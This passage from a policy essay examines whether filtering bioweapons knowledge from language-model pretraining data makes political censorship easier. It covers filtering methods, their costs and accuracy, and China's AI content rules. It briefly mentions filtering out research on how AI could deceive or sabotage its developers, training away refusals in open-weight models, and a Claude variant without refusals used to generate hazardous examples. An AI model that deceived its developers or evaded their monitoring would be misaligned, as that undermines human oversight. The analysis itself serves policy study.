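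In reply, Ball and Hackemann say that such protection depends on a strong rule of law and on a state willing and technically able to check the behavior of models, including foreign ones. Many countries have no comparable legislation, and the current US administration has rejected proposals for it and repealed existing rules. They also cite research showing that the average level of liberal democracy in the world has fallen to its 1985 level, and that freedom of expression has deteriorated in nearly a quarter of all countries. Fewer people can therefore rely on courts for this protection than a decade ago.

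Censorship by companies is harder to prevent than censorship by law. Ball and Hackemann think the US constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models. But the First Amendment, which protects free speech, might to some extent also protect a company that manipulates its own model. An American court could therefore strike down a law that added political subjects to a list of hazardous ones, but be unable to stop a company from making the same addition itself, perhaps after a private request from an official.

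Courts also need somebody to bring a case. Unlike a publisher whose book the state seizes, someone whose reporting a company has dropped from its pretraining data will probably never find out, and might struggle to show any injury. Courts are better placed to stop filtering from widening when a statute on weapons content gives a later government the legal power to add categories, because a statute is public and the people it binds can challenge it.

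### Filtering as a route to open models

The defenders' most interesting argument is that filtering could make it easier to release models openly. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the *Deep Ignorance* work, exists largely to study and release open models. In the group's account of the project, O'Brien and colleagues explain that safeguards such as refusals and input filters are plausible only when people use a model through an interface that the developer monitors. With only those safeguards, a company that wants to prevent misuse has to keep the model on its own computers and watch what people ask it. EleutherAI wanted safeguards that suited the open AI community. If a model never learned the dangerous material, a developer could let anyone download it.

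In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, senior author Yarin Gal said the aim was to build models that developers can distribute to everyone without raising the risk of misuse.

If a hazard filter persuades a developer to release a model's weights, it would also give users some protection against a political filter added later. The owner of a closed model can change what it will discuss overnight, for every user at once. People who have downloaded a model can keep the old version, study it and train away its refusals. They can probably also restore, with little effort, any removed political or religious writing that is still easy to find.

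Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, removed cyber-related data from the pretraining text and later training tasks for its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It said it did not want to release open weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. Moonshot had released the weights by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

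The Moonshot case only partly supports the defenders. Moonshot filtered a powerful model and then released its weights, but it might have released them without the filter. The filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so the filter can't have made it harmless. Hacking tools are also not usually mass-casualty weapons, so a critic could cite Moonshot as an example of the list of filtered technical topics getting longer.

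Someone who downloads an open-weight model can test what it knows but cannot tell which documents its developer left out of the training data. EleutherAI went further than most developers by releasing its filtering code and an unfiltered model to compare with the filtered ones, though it did not release the removed documents, as a precaution.

One objection to that openness is that anyone can reuse published filtering code. O'Brien and colleagues say that their method would work in other domains. They built the blocklist by having a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 biology papers, and somebody else could do the same with 24,000 dissident essays. But publication also lets critics study how a public filter selects documents to reject. If a company published its list of terms, anyone could check whether a politician's name was on it. If the filter were secret, a censor inside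 the company could still use it, and outsiders couldn't inspect it.

### Writing down what the filter removes

None of this stops the people who run a filter from changing their minds, but several proposals would make that harder. Some come from Ball and Hackemann, who write about AI models in general, and others from Bloomfield and colleagues, whose rules for pathogen data would need to be adapted for language models.

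A published definition of what the filter removes guards mainly against the attitude-altering slope, because it keeps the precedent narrow. Suppose a company has committed in writing to removing only material that helps people build mass-casualty weapons. If the legal department then asks an engineer to delete reports of a lawsuit, the engineer can object that the reports don't fit the definition, and so can a journalist who hears of the request.

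The definition of hazardous data has to be tight enough to exclude something. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that specify, for instance, the family of virus, the characteristics under study and the quantity of data, so that officials have little room for judgement. They criticise existing US policy because scientists must judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own provisional data levels repeatedly use the same phrase, which suggests that such wording is hard to avoid. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write a firmer definition and apply it to all scientists, whoever funds them. A company that writes its own definition has no such board overseeing it and can change the definition when it likes. At most, a consumer-protection agency might treat the company as deceiving customers if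 it secretly departed from its definition.

Developers would disclose which categories they actually removed, and perhaps the number of documents in each. This is one of the few proposals that addresses how easy it is to add new categories once a filter exists. Having to announce each addition would discourage developers from expanding the filter, because the announcement could embarrass them even if the engineering remained easy.

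Companies are unlikely to volunteer the information, so a regulator would have to compel them. EleutherAI says private developers keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and because details could expose them to copyright suits. Ball and Hackemann note that the EU's AI Act already makes developers disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and they suggest building on that requirement. Even then, it can be hard to tell from a label what a category contains, since one called "security" might hold papers on nerve agents or reports of police violence.

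An outside auditor could compare the label with the documents. Publishing the documents would defeat the filter's purpose, because it would release the material the filter was meant to withhold, already gathered in one place. Medical researchers can already analyse sensitive records without taking copies. Bloomfield and colleagues describe "trusted research environments", which hold health records in England and elsewhere. Approved researchers send their code to the data and receive only checked results, and some of these systems keep a public log of every analysis. An auditor could search a developer's discarded documents in the same way for the names of opposition parties, religious movements or the developer's own critics, without taking copies of the virology papers among them.

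Audits would be most useful for catching additions to a filter that are each too small for outsiders to notice. They depend on a regulator with the power to demand access, and they fail when the regulator wants the material removed. Ball and Hackemann raise this problem themselves, and it is one reason they want tests that don't need the developer's help. They find that existing censorship tests mostly cover narrow topics, such as Chinese censorship or the suppression of facts about historical figures. Such tests can also find only the gaps their designers thought to look for.

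### Making removals lapse, and letting people contest them

People tend to treat an old restriction as settled and argue only about the next one. Expiry dates work against that habit. If every filtered category lapsed after three years, for example, its supporters would have to make the case for it again.

The proposals for pathogen data come close to including an expiry. Bloomfield and colleagues want their board to revisit the rules regularly, but those reviews could add restrictions as easily as remove them. Their exemption for serious outbreaks is more like a true expiry, because it depends on an event in the world. Restrictions sometimes shrink even without a deadline. US officials have taken pathogens off their list of regulated agents, and Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026.

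A legislature could put an expiry date in a statute, but a company could only promise one. Renewal might become a formality, particularly if no official wanted to be responsible for letting a bioweapons rule lapse. Expiry also takes effect slowly when the filtering was done in pretraining. An operator can switch off an output filter the day a category lapses, but a model trained without the subject will lack that knowledge until someone trains it further or replaces it.

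An appeals process would make the people who apply a vague rule justify their decisions to someone who could overrule them. At the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, committees decide which scientists may use certain genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the committees can take months, that their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal, and that scientists have complained that some look arbitrary or seem intended to block disfavoured lines of study. If the complaints are fair, a rule meant to protect patients' privacy has sometimes been used to steer research, which is a small case of scope creep. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body, and point out that other US agencies already provide independent tribunals.

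Appeals work well when the affected person can see the decision. A biologist knows when a chatbot has refused a question or a committee has turned down a request. But a reader who gets little detail about a strike or a sect has no decision to appeal, and may conclude that little happened.

### Fuller versions for vetted researchers

Developers could also keep the hazardous knowledge and give it only to people with a good reason to have it. This would spare biologists some of the damage from a broad filter. It would also let some outsiders compare a fuller model with the public one, and they might notice if the public one began to lose other subjects.

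Training a separate model for each group of users would be very expensive. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead leaving hazardous knowledge out of the model and letting trusted users connect it to a database that contains the missing material. This would work because filtered models can still use hazardous text in the prompt.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module for each sensitive subject to the layers of an ordinary language model. The virology module, for example, always learns from virology text, while the rest of the model learns from that text only part of the time. On ordinary text, the main part of the model does the learning, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that it learns to work with or without one. After training, the operator can switch off the virology module,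 which removes much of the model's skill in virology.

Each score is the share of a normal model's training, on all subjects, that would produce the same performance on a given subject. A score of 0.6 means the model does as well as a normal one did 60 per cent of the way through training. In a trial with children's stories, the subjects left switched on averaged 0.95, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered text. One switched-off subject scored 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. The method also matched filtering in a larger model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Switched-off subjects were harder to restore by retraining than those removed by unlearning, although the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text.

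A single training run produced all five versions of the model, at a fifth of the cost of filtering and training five times. That would appeal to a developer who wants to serve both hospitals and the public from one system, and also to one who wants to serve different governments. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of removable subjects in the story experiment from four to twenty, the model still kept them apart, and nothing in the method requires the subjects to be dangerous. A company could give elections or religion a module and switch it off country by country. It would have to sort the training text by subject before training began, so a government could not use the method to remove a new subject from a finished model. Still, of all the proposals for keeping filtering narrow, this one most reduces the cost of removing additional subjects.

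It also requires someone to decide who counts as a researcher. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The company may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", and the terms mention no appeal. OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. The programme's description acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. The company has a further programme for vetted partners, covering its most capable biology models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* presents this programme as a way to give defenders an advantage.

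Conditions on access are understandable for virology, but they favour large institutions over independent scientists and could get people used to asking a company for permission to learn something. A regulator could require equal treatment and outside review of refusals. Without a regulator, a developer could deny access to critics as easily as to suspected terrorists.

### Keeping several models available

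Ball and Hackemann also want developers to compete, because knowing that a model suppresses something is of little use to people who have no other model to use. They compare AI with journalism, where no newspaper is neutral and readers are better off with several. Having a range of models limits the harm if one company widens its filter, though it doesn't stop a company from doing so. It also makes the widening easier to spot, because a question that one model avoids may get a full answer from another.

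Competition authorities could help by blocking mergers, and governments by buying from more than one supplier. But Ball and Hackemann describe a market of a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, with high barriers to entry. Variety also fails as a safeguard when developers all obey the same law, or when they train their models on one another's output and inherit the same gaps.

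Hazard filtering is less effective when developers make different choices about what to remove, because one capable unfiltered model that anyone can download undoes much of the good of filtering the others. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore say their rules can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar. But differences between developers also protect against censorship. Developers could keep both protections by agreeing on a short list of things that everyone removes and making their own choices about the rest. Each addition to the shared list reduces that variety, so an international agreement on hazardous biology would need a way to refuse additions as well as a way to make them.

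## Does a hazard filter make the next filter cheaper?

Adding a subject to a filter takes work as well as permission. A company that has already filtered out weapons science has done some of that work, so removing something else later may take less work. Volokh's cost-lowering slope therefore depends on how much of the first filter can be reused for other subjects.

### The parts of a pretraining filter

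Any saving matters mostly in pretraining, where a filter involves six steps.

| Step | What a second filter can reuse | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Define the category | Little beyond the format | The definition |
| Label examples | Labelling software and prompts | The examples |
| Train a classifier | The underlying language model and the code | A short final round of training |
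| Run it over the data | All the software | The computation |
| Retrain the model | The training code | The whole run, unless a new model is due anyway |
| Test what the model lost | Tests of general ability | Tests of the removed subject |

The definition of what to remove is the part of a filter that carries over least to a new subject. To remove medicine, Rathi and Radford first had to define it, and they worked mostly from the topics in three sets of medical test questions. They counted virology, neurology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or childcare. Those choices would not help anyone define a political subject. Once a definition is written, though, it can be easy to apply. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic wrote theirs as a "constitution", a description of the content to flag, and one of their classifiers was a large language model with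 that description in its prompt. A developer could switch that classifier to another subject by rewriting the prompt.

Labelling takes more effort. O'Brien and colleagues began with the papers behind their blocklist, which other researchers had already picked out, and 66,360 on ordinary biology. Nearly all of these were scientific papers, but pretraining data contains every kind of writing, so the team used a language model to rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles. They used another model to label about 75,000 web pages. Their classifier was trained on 198,184 documents in total. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they created harmful examples by having a version of Claude without the usual refusals answer hazardous questions.

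A political censor would need new examples but could produce them in the same way, and probably more cheaply. Judging whether a virology paper is dangerous takes a specialist, but most people who follow the news could tell whether an article is about a particular strike.

Rathi and Radford's labelling method would be the easiest to adapt to a new subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one sort of content. One language model described each feature and another picked out the medical ones. About 600 remained after the researchers discarded those with unreliable descriptions. They labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a word already labelled as medical. Someone could label text about a religion the same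 way by asking the second model to pick out features related to that religion. The method might fail on subjects for which the model has too few distinct features. But Rathi and Radford also tried cruder labels, applied to whole sentences or documents, and these worked nearly as well.

Their classifier was a simple one fitted on top of a small language model they had trained themselves. When they trained the language model on half medical papers and half educational web pages, instead of web pages alone, its accuracy at spotting medical text hardly changed. The same language model would therefore probably work for other subjects, and only the classifier would need replacing.

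A developer can widen or narrow an existing filter within its subject by changing one number. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier to score each document and deleted those that scored above a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduced the share of documents deleted in the last phase of training from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent.

Retraining is by far the most expensive step, and how much of it a new subject requires depends on when the developer decides to remove that subject. Rathi and Radford found that a filter applied only after the first 40 per cent of training was roughly ten times less effective than one applied from the start. A developer who decides late therefore gets a weak filter or pays for a new run. But large developers train new models regularly, and if they can wait for the next run, they pay only for the extra filtering.

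Any developer can reuse standard questions on history, common sense and other general topics to check whether a filter has harmed the rest of the model. But checking whether the filtered subject is gone requires a new test for each subject, and good ones are hard to write. O'Brien and colleagues threw out nearly a third of their biology test because the answers could be guessed. A company quietly removing a news story might be less rigorous, and could just ask the model about the story a few dozen times.

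### What the filters cost and how accurate they were

The three main experiments report different measures. F1, the usual measure of a classifier's accuracy, combines recall (the share of target documents the classifier catches) with precision (the share of the documents it catches that are targets). A perfect score is 1.

| | Extra computation | F1 | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
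| O'Brien and colleagues | 0.61 to 0.83% of training | 0.61 to 0.73 for the blocklist alone | 8.4% in the main phase, or 0.9% with the most permissive filter |
| Chen and colleagues | Not published | 0.94 | Not published |
| Rathi and Radford | "A small fraction" of training | 0.94 for documents, 0.89 for tokens | 18% flagged as medical |

O'Brien and colleagues break down the computation their filter used by task. About two-thirds went on producing labels, by rewriting papers and judging web pages. Training the classifier took about 2 per cent, and running it over the data took the rest. Nearly all of this work was specific to biology, so a filter for a second subject would need about as much computation as the first. On this evidence, building a hazard filter does little to reduce the computation needed for the next one, because filtering already took little computation.

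The figure of less than 1 per cent, however, understates the chip time filtering needs, because it counts arithmetic operations and small models tend to use powerful chips inefficiently. The filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, whereas training one of the models took 15,632, so filtering added nearly a fifth to the chip time. The proportion should be much smaller for a commercial model, since the chip time for filtering depends mainly on the amount of text, while that for training also rises with the size of the model.

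The accuracy scores call for more caution. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98 per cent of the target documents in their tests, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. The researchers did not measure accuracy on the real pretraining data because labelling enough of it would have been too hard.

Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's test score can be misleading. Their most accurate classifier, a large Claude model with the constitution in its prompt, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on everything, so they used a smaller one that scored 0.94. They also tried filtering with both together. A model trained on the text that remained did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text, when the filter was meant to make it do worse. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones they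 had used to test the classifiers.

A developer filtering a new subject could also build a classifier that looked accurate and learn only after an expensive training run that the filter had not worked. Experience filtering bioweapons material would help the team expect this, but they would still not know which classifier would work on, say, religious texts.

### Filters that came before

Developers deleted text from training data in bulk well before they worried about bioweapons. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google engineers made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used it to train a language model called T5. Among other clean-up steps, they deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of more than 400 "dirty, naughty, obscene, and otherwise bad words".

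Orr (2023), in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, interviewed one of C4's creators about that choice. Engineers at Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, had compiled the list to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions. None of the nine people working on T5 was responsible for the quality of the dataset. They were reluctant to decide what counted as acceptable web content, and Google would not have let them release a list of their own, so they used Shutterstock's, which the creator called "the best bad option".

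Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the list had removed. The list cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8 per cent, but the text shrank by about a fifth, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. When the researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics.

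The list also affected some groups more than others. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate each document's dialect and found that the list had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Some of the removed pages discussed legislation on same-sex marriage, so the list was removing political text from pretraining data years before anyone published an experiment on filtering out weapons science.

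C4 is also a small, complete example of a cost-lowering slope. Engineers used a tool that others had built for a search box to decide what a language model would learn, because it was free and already available. The example supports the critics' general point that people reuse filters for purposes their makers never considered, but it weakens the more specific claim that hazard filtering starts the process.

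*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful content out of pretraining data. Besides word lists, developers used lists of banned websites, toxicity classifiers trained on abusive comments, and quality filters. A quality filter compares each page with text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia, and deletes pages that differ too much. OpenAI used one for GPT-3.

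Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven of these filters on samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of people each one removed. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. The quality filters removed far more and affected men more than women. The stricter one removed 45 per cent of mentions of Western men and 33 per cent of mentions of Western women. The problem with dialect also persists in newer filters. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that most automated filters are more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

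Of these filters, the quality filter is the closest to what a political censor would want. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* argues that treating any collection of texts as high quality involves an ideology about language. A developer could use the same software to impose a political ideology, by replacing Wikipedia with a ruling party's newspaper as the standard of good text. The software would then delete pages that differed too much from the newspaper.

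Older filters mostly sort text by vocabulary, source or style. A hazard filter has to sort by subject and separate closely related topics, such as dangerous virology and ordinary biology. The same ability would help someone remove the writings of one sect while keeping those of a similar one. But several of the classifiers that Chen and colleagues tried were standard designs, and one method just searched for names on a list.

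A hazard filter's more important contribution to later filters may be evidence that a model can lose much of its knowledge of one field and keep nearly everything else. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the average score on general tests by about half a percentage point.

Researchers who build hazard filters have also suggested further uses for them. Chen and colleagues propose removing AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive or sabotage its developers. Rathi and Radford mention filtering information about how developers test and monitor their models, and stories about AI systems turning against people. These proposals all aim to make AI safer, though removing the stories would extend filtering beyond technical material to fiction.

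### Compact subjects and scattered ones

Virology is convenient to remove because its vocabulary is distinctive. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "phlebovirus", "BHK-T7 cells" and "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis", which rarely appear in non-scientific writing. Writing about virology is also concentrated in a few places. In the last phase of training, most of the documents the filters removed came from a collection of scientific papers and from ordinary web pages, and many of the removed web pages were scientific papers too.

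Suppose a government wants a model to know nothing about a massacre of protesters. The massacre appears in news reports and court records, but also in memoirs, novels, travel guides and arguments about other massacres. Writers may refer to it only by its date or by the name of the square where it happened. A blocklist that contained only the official name would miss many of these references. Adding "square", "students" and "June" would catch more of them, but would also remove many unrelated documents, such as school timetables.

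A classifier would do better, but it would still have to deal with documents that are partly about the massacre. A biography of a minister who resigned over it might spend two pages on the killings and three hundred on the rest of the minister's life. If the filter keeps the book, the model learns about the massacre. Deleting the book also removes everything it says about the minister, and enough such deletions will leave the model with little information about the country's politics in that decade.

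None of the filtering experiments described so far removed a political event, but one came close by accidentally removing some recent history. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove dangerous biology, but the COVID-19 pandemic had spread the vocabulary of virology through every kind of writing. Even with a classifier checking the documents the blocklist flagged, their filter deleted a news story about oil prices and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of the virus. They describe non-technical discussion of the pandemic, including its economic and social effects, as a common source of false positives.

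Medical content is also scattered across documents. Rathi and Radford found that about 77 per cent of the documents in their collection of educational web pages contained at least one medical word. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the collection, and about half the text in those documents was not medical. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents.

That technique is the part of hazard filtering that ought to worry critics most, because in principle it would let a censor take the two pages on the massacre out of the biography and keep the other three hundred. It might still work poorly, because a capable model could infer from the remaining mentions of a resignation, a curfew and a wave of exiles that something had happened. The technique also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to theirs, even a small increase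 made the filter much weaker. They could make up for a poor classifier by deleting more aggressively, but then the models got worse at everything else. Labelling errors are likely to be more common where a subject has no vocabulary of its own.

A famous massacre therefore only partly resembles the content that O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to remove well. Its date and death toll are precise facts, but they appear in too many documents.

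Censors, however, can often make do with a less thorough filter than safety researchers need. A bioweapons filter has to withstand someone determined to get the information out, whereas a political filter mostly succeeds if ordinary users get a vague answer and move on. Many of the things a company or ministry might want to hide are also little known. A lawsuit against the developer or a strike in a provincial town might appear in a few hundred documents, nearly all of which name the parties. A short list of names would be enough to remove most of those documents with almost no effect on the rest of the model, and no one needs a hazard filter to make such a list.

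### Who acts when filtering gets cheaper

A simple model helps to show whose behaviour a cheaper filter would change. Suppose that an actor removes a subject from a model only if

V > F + R + D

V is how much the actor values the removal. F is the cost of what the filters share, such as the software and the people who know how to use it. R is the work specific to the new subject, including its definition and labels. D is the damage to the model's usefulness and to the actor's reputation.

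The following numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose F is 10, R is 2 and D is 3. The actor must then value the removal at more than 15. If a safety team has already built the machinery, F might fall to 1, which would lower the threshold to 6.

An actor with a V of 100 removes the subject whether or not the cost falls. This might be a government as committed to censorship as that of China, where AI companies already use keyword lists. An actor with a V of 3 doesn't remove it in either case. An actor with a V of 8, perhaps a company that would like to please a foreign regulator, removes it only once the cost has fallen. Lower costs therefore change the behavior only of actors whose V lies between the new threshold and the old one. Nobody seems to have counted these actors, but hazard filtering could lead to a good deal of wider removal if there are many of them,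 and very little if most actors care either intensely about censorship or hardly at all.

The history of C4 matters in this model because large developers already had software for scoring and deleting web pages, and staff who knew how to run it. If ordinary data cleaning had already brought F down to 2, the threshold would have been 7 before anyone filtered for weapons, and hazard filtering would lower it only to 6. The company with a V of 8 would have acted even without the hazard filter. This seems closer to the truth for developers that already clean their data on a large scale than a fall in F from 10 to 1. The bigger fall is more plausible for a newcomer that copies published filtering code.

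Hazard filtering can also change D. Evidence that a model still works without a whole field makes further removal look less risky. But publicity about filtering may prompt journalists to look for gaps, which increases the harm to a company's reputation. Removing scattered subjects also does more damage. If removing a famous massacre made D 8 instead of 3, the threshold would be 11 even with the cheap machinery, and the company with a V of 8 would not remove it. Each further removal also leaves less text for the model to learn from.

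R is falling for reasons that have little to do with hazard filtering. As general-purpose language models improve, someone who has never seen a bioweapons filter will be able to get a usable classifier by describing a subject in a paragraph.

The model assumes that people remove material because they want it gone. The C4 engineers did not want to delete debates about same-sex marriage, so their V for that subject was zero, but their filter removed such pages anyway because they contained words on a list the team used for another reason. A developer that makes its bioweapons filter stricter to be safe could lose pandemic reporting in the same way.

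## China's ideological filtering: did it depend on hazard filtering?

China requires its AI companies to remove political content, and the dates of the government's rules allow a rough test of the slippery-slope argument. If hazard filtering led to ideological filtering there, we would expect officials to have asked for the removal of weapons knowledge first, or companies to have built their political filters from tools made to filter hazardous science.

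### One list of forbidden content

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the government issued in July 2023. As Pan and Xu (2026) summarise it in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the regulation requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from producing content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could shape public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch, and 238 services did so in 2024.

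The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the rest of the Chinese internet, enforces these rules. After a campaign that began in April 2025, it reported that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other firms had improved the software they use to block politically sensitive and pornographic content.

The Measures contain little engineering detail. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, supplied more in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Most of that document's tests reappear in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard's English translation is titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

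Under the standard, a company must sample each source of training data, such as a website or a public dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It must filter what it collects using keywords, classifiers or human checks. People then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96 per cent must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the whole collection, and 98 per cent of that sample must be clean.

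The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update at least once a week, and classifiers that cover 31 kinds of risk. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets. Seven cover harm to individuals, such as defamation and invasion of privacy, and two cover inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

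A single list therefore covers both political and commercial content, but it does not name knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An official could place such knowledge under "endangering national security" or a catch-all item for anything else the law prohibits. But a company could apparently meet the minimum numbers without writing any keywords about virology.

Those minimums show what the drafters cared about most. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for trade secrets or copyright. It is also aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a criterion that would be poorly suited to stopping someone from making a weapon in private.

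The drafters penalised unnecessary refusals as well as forbidden answers. Each company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoided politics would fail. The Anthropic model that left many of SecureBio's harmless biology prompts unanswered would also fail a test with a 5 per cent limit.

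It is hard to know how closely companies follow these rules. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the May 2024 draft, the standard is formally only a recommendation and companies run the tests themselves. However, officials also test models before approving them. NetEase, which sells compliance services, reports that provincial regulators often want higher scores than the standard requires, and advises developers to aim for a refusal rate of 97 per cent.

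The rules on training data look easier to evade. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies may train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. The Georgetown University centre that translated the final standard also doubts whether China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

### Political rules came before weapons rules

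In one sentence of its February 2024 technical document, TC260 asked companies to watch for long-term dangers, including the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The sentence was separate from the document's list of 31 risks, and TC260 attached no test to it and did not ask anyone to remove anything. Bit Wise points out that the drafters of the national standard dropped this sentence.

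The earliest Chinese request to exclude weapons knowledge from training data appears to date from September 2024. One line in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) advises developers to leave out sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The line sets no threshold and describes no check. DataGuidance's *China*, a legal summary, describes the framework as guidance, not a mandatory law or national standard.

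TC260 published a second version, which explains the danger more fully, on 15 September 2025 (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). In a passage quoted by China Daily, TC260 warns that broad training datasets may contain basic knowledge about these weapons, and that extremists could use AI to learn how to make them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

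| Date | Document | Treatment of weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Interim Measures | No specific rule |
| February 2024 | Technical document | One sentence of warning, with no test |
| May 2024 | Draft national standard | Sentence dropped |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Advice to exclude it from training data |
| April 2025 | National standard issued | Absent from the list of 31 risks |
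| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Longer warning about its presence in training data |

The binding political rules came 14 months before the first known advice about weapons data, and two years before O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. published their experiments on filtering weapons science. Seven months after TC260 gave its advice, the national standard it was responsible for came out with politics on the list but still not weapons.

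Published rules don't show everything companies were doing. A Chinese developer might have privately removed weapons material before anyone asked it to, just as American companies did some filtering without describing it. But an unannounced filter is unlikely to have given officials the idea of censoring chatbots, especially when they already had a much closer precedent.

That model was internet censorship. In its 2024 technical document, TC260 defined "illegal and unhealthy information" by citing 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types of content from an existing regulation for websites and online platforms. It also barred companies from training on any information that the authorities block under China's cybersecurity rules, which made the country's existing web blocking a filter for pretraining data.

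China's national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the document, alongside Baidu, Alibaba and other companies that already had to censor their own platforms. China's records show unusually clearly that its political filters for AI grew out of internet censorship, not out of a weapons filter.

### How the models respond

Pan and Xu tried to measure how the rules affect what people can learn from chatbots. In 2023 and 2025, they asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on Chinese social media, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

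When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers also tended to be shorter.

Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect censorship. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as OpenAI's models.

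These differences could have causes other than regulation. Chinese companies may train on different text, have less computing power or serve customers who want different things. Pan and Xu therefore repeated the questions in English. All the models refused less often in English, but language mattered much less than whether the model was Chinese. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

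ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused least, but its academic origins might explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. Their results are consistent with political rules being enough to produce it, and give no reason to add hazard filtering as a cause.

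### Answers written and then hidden

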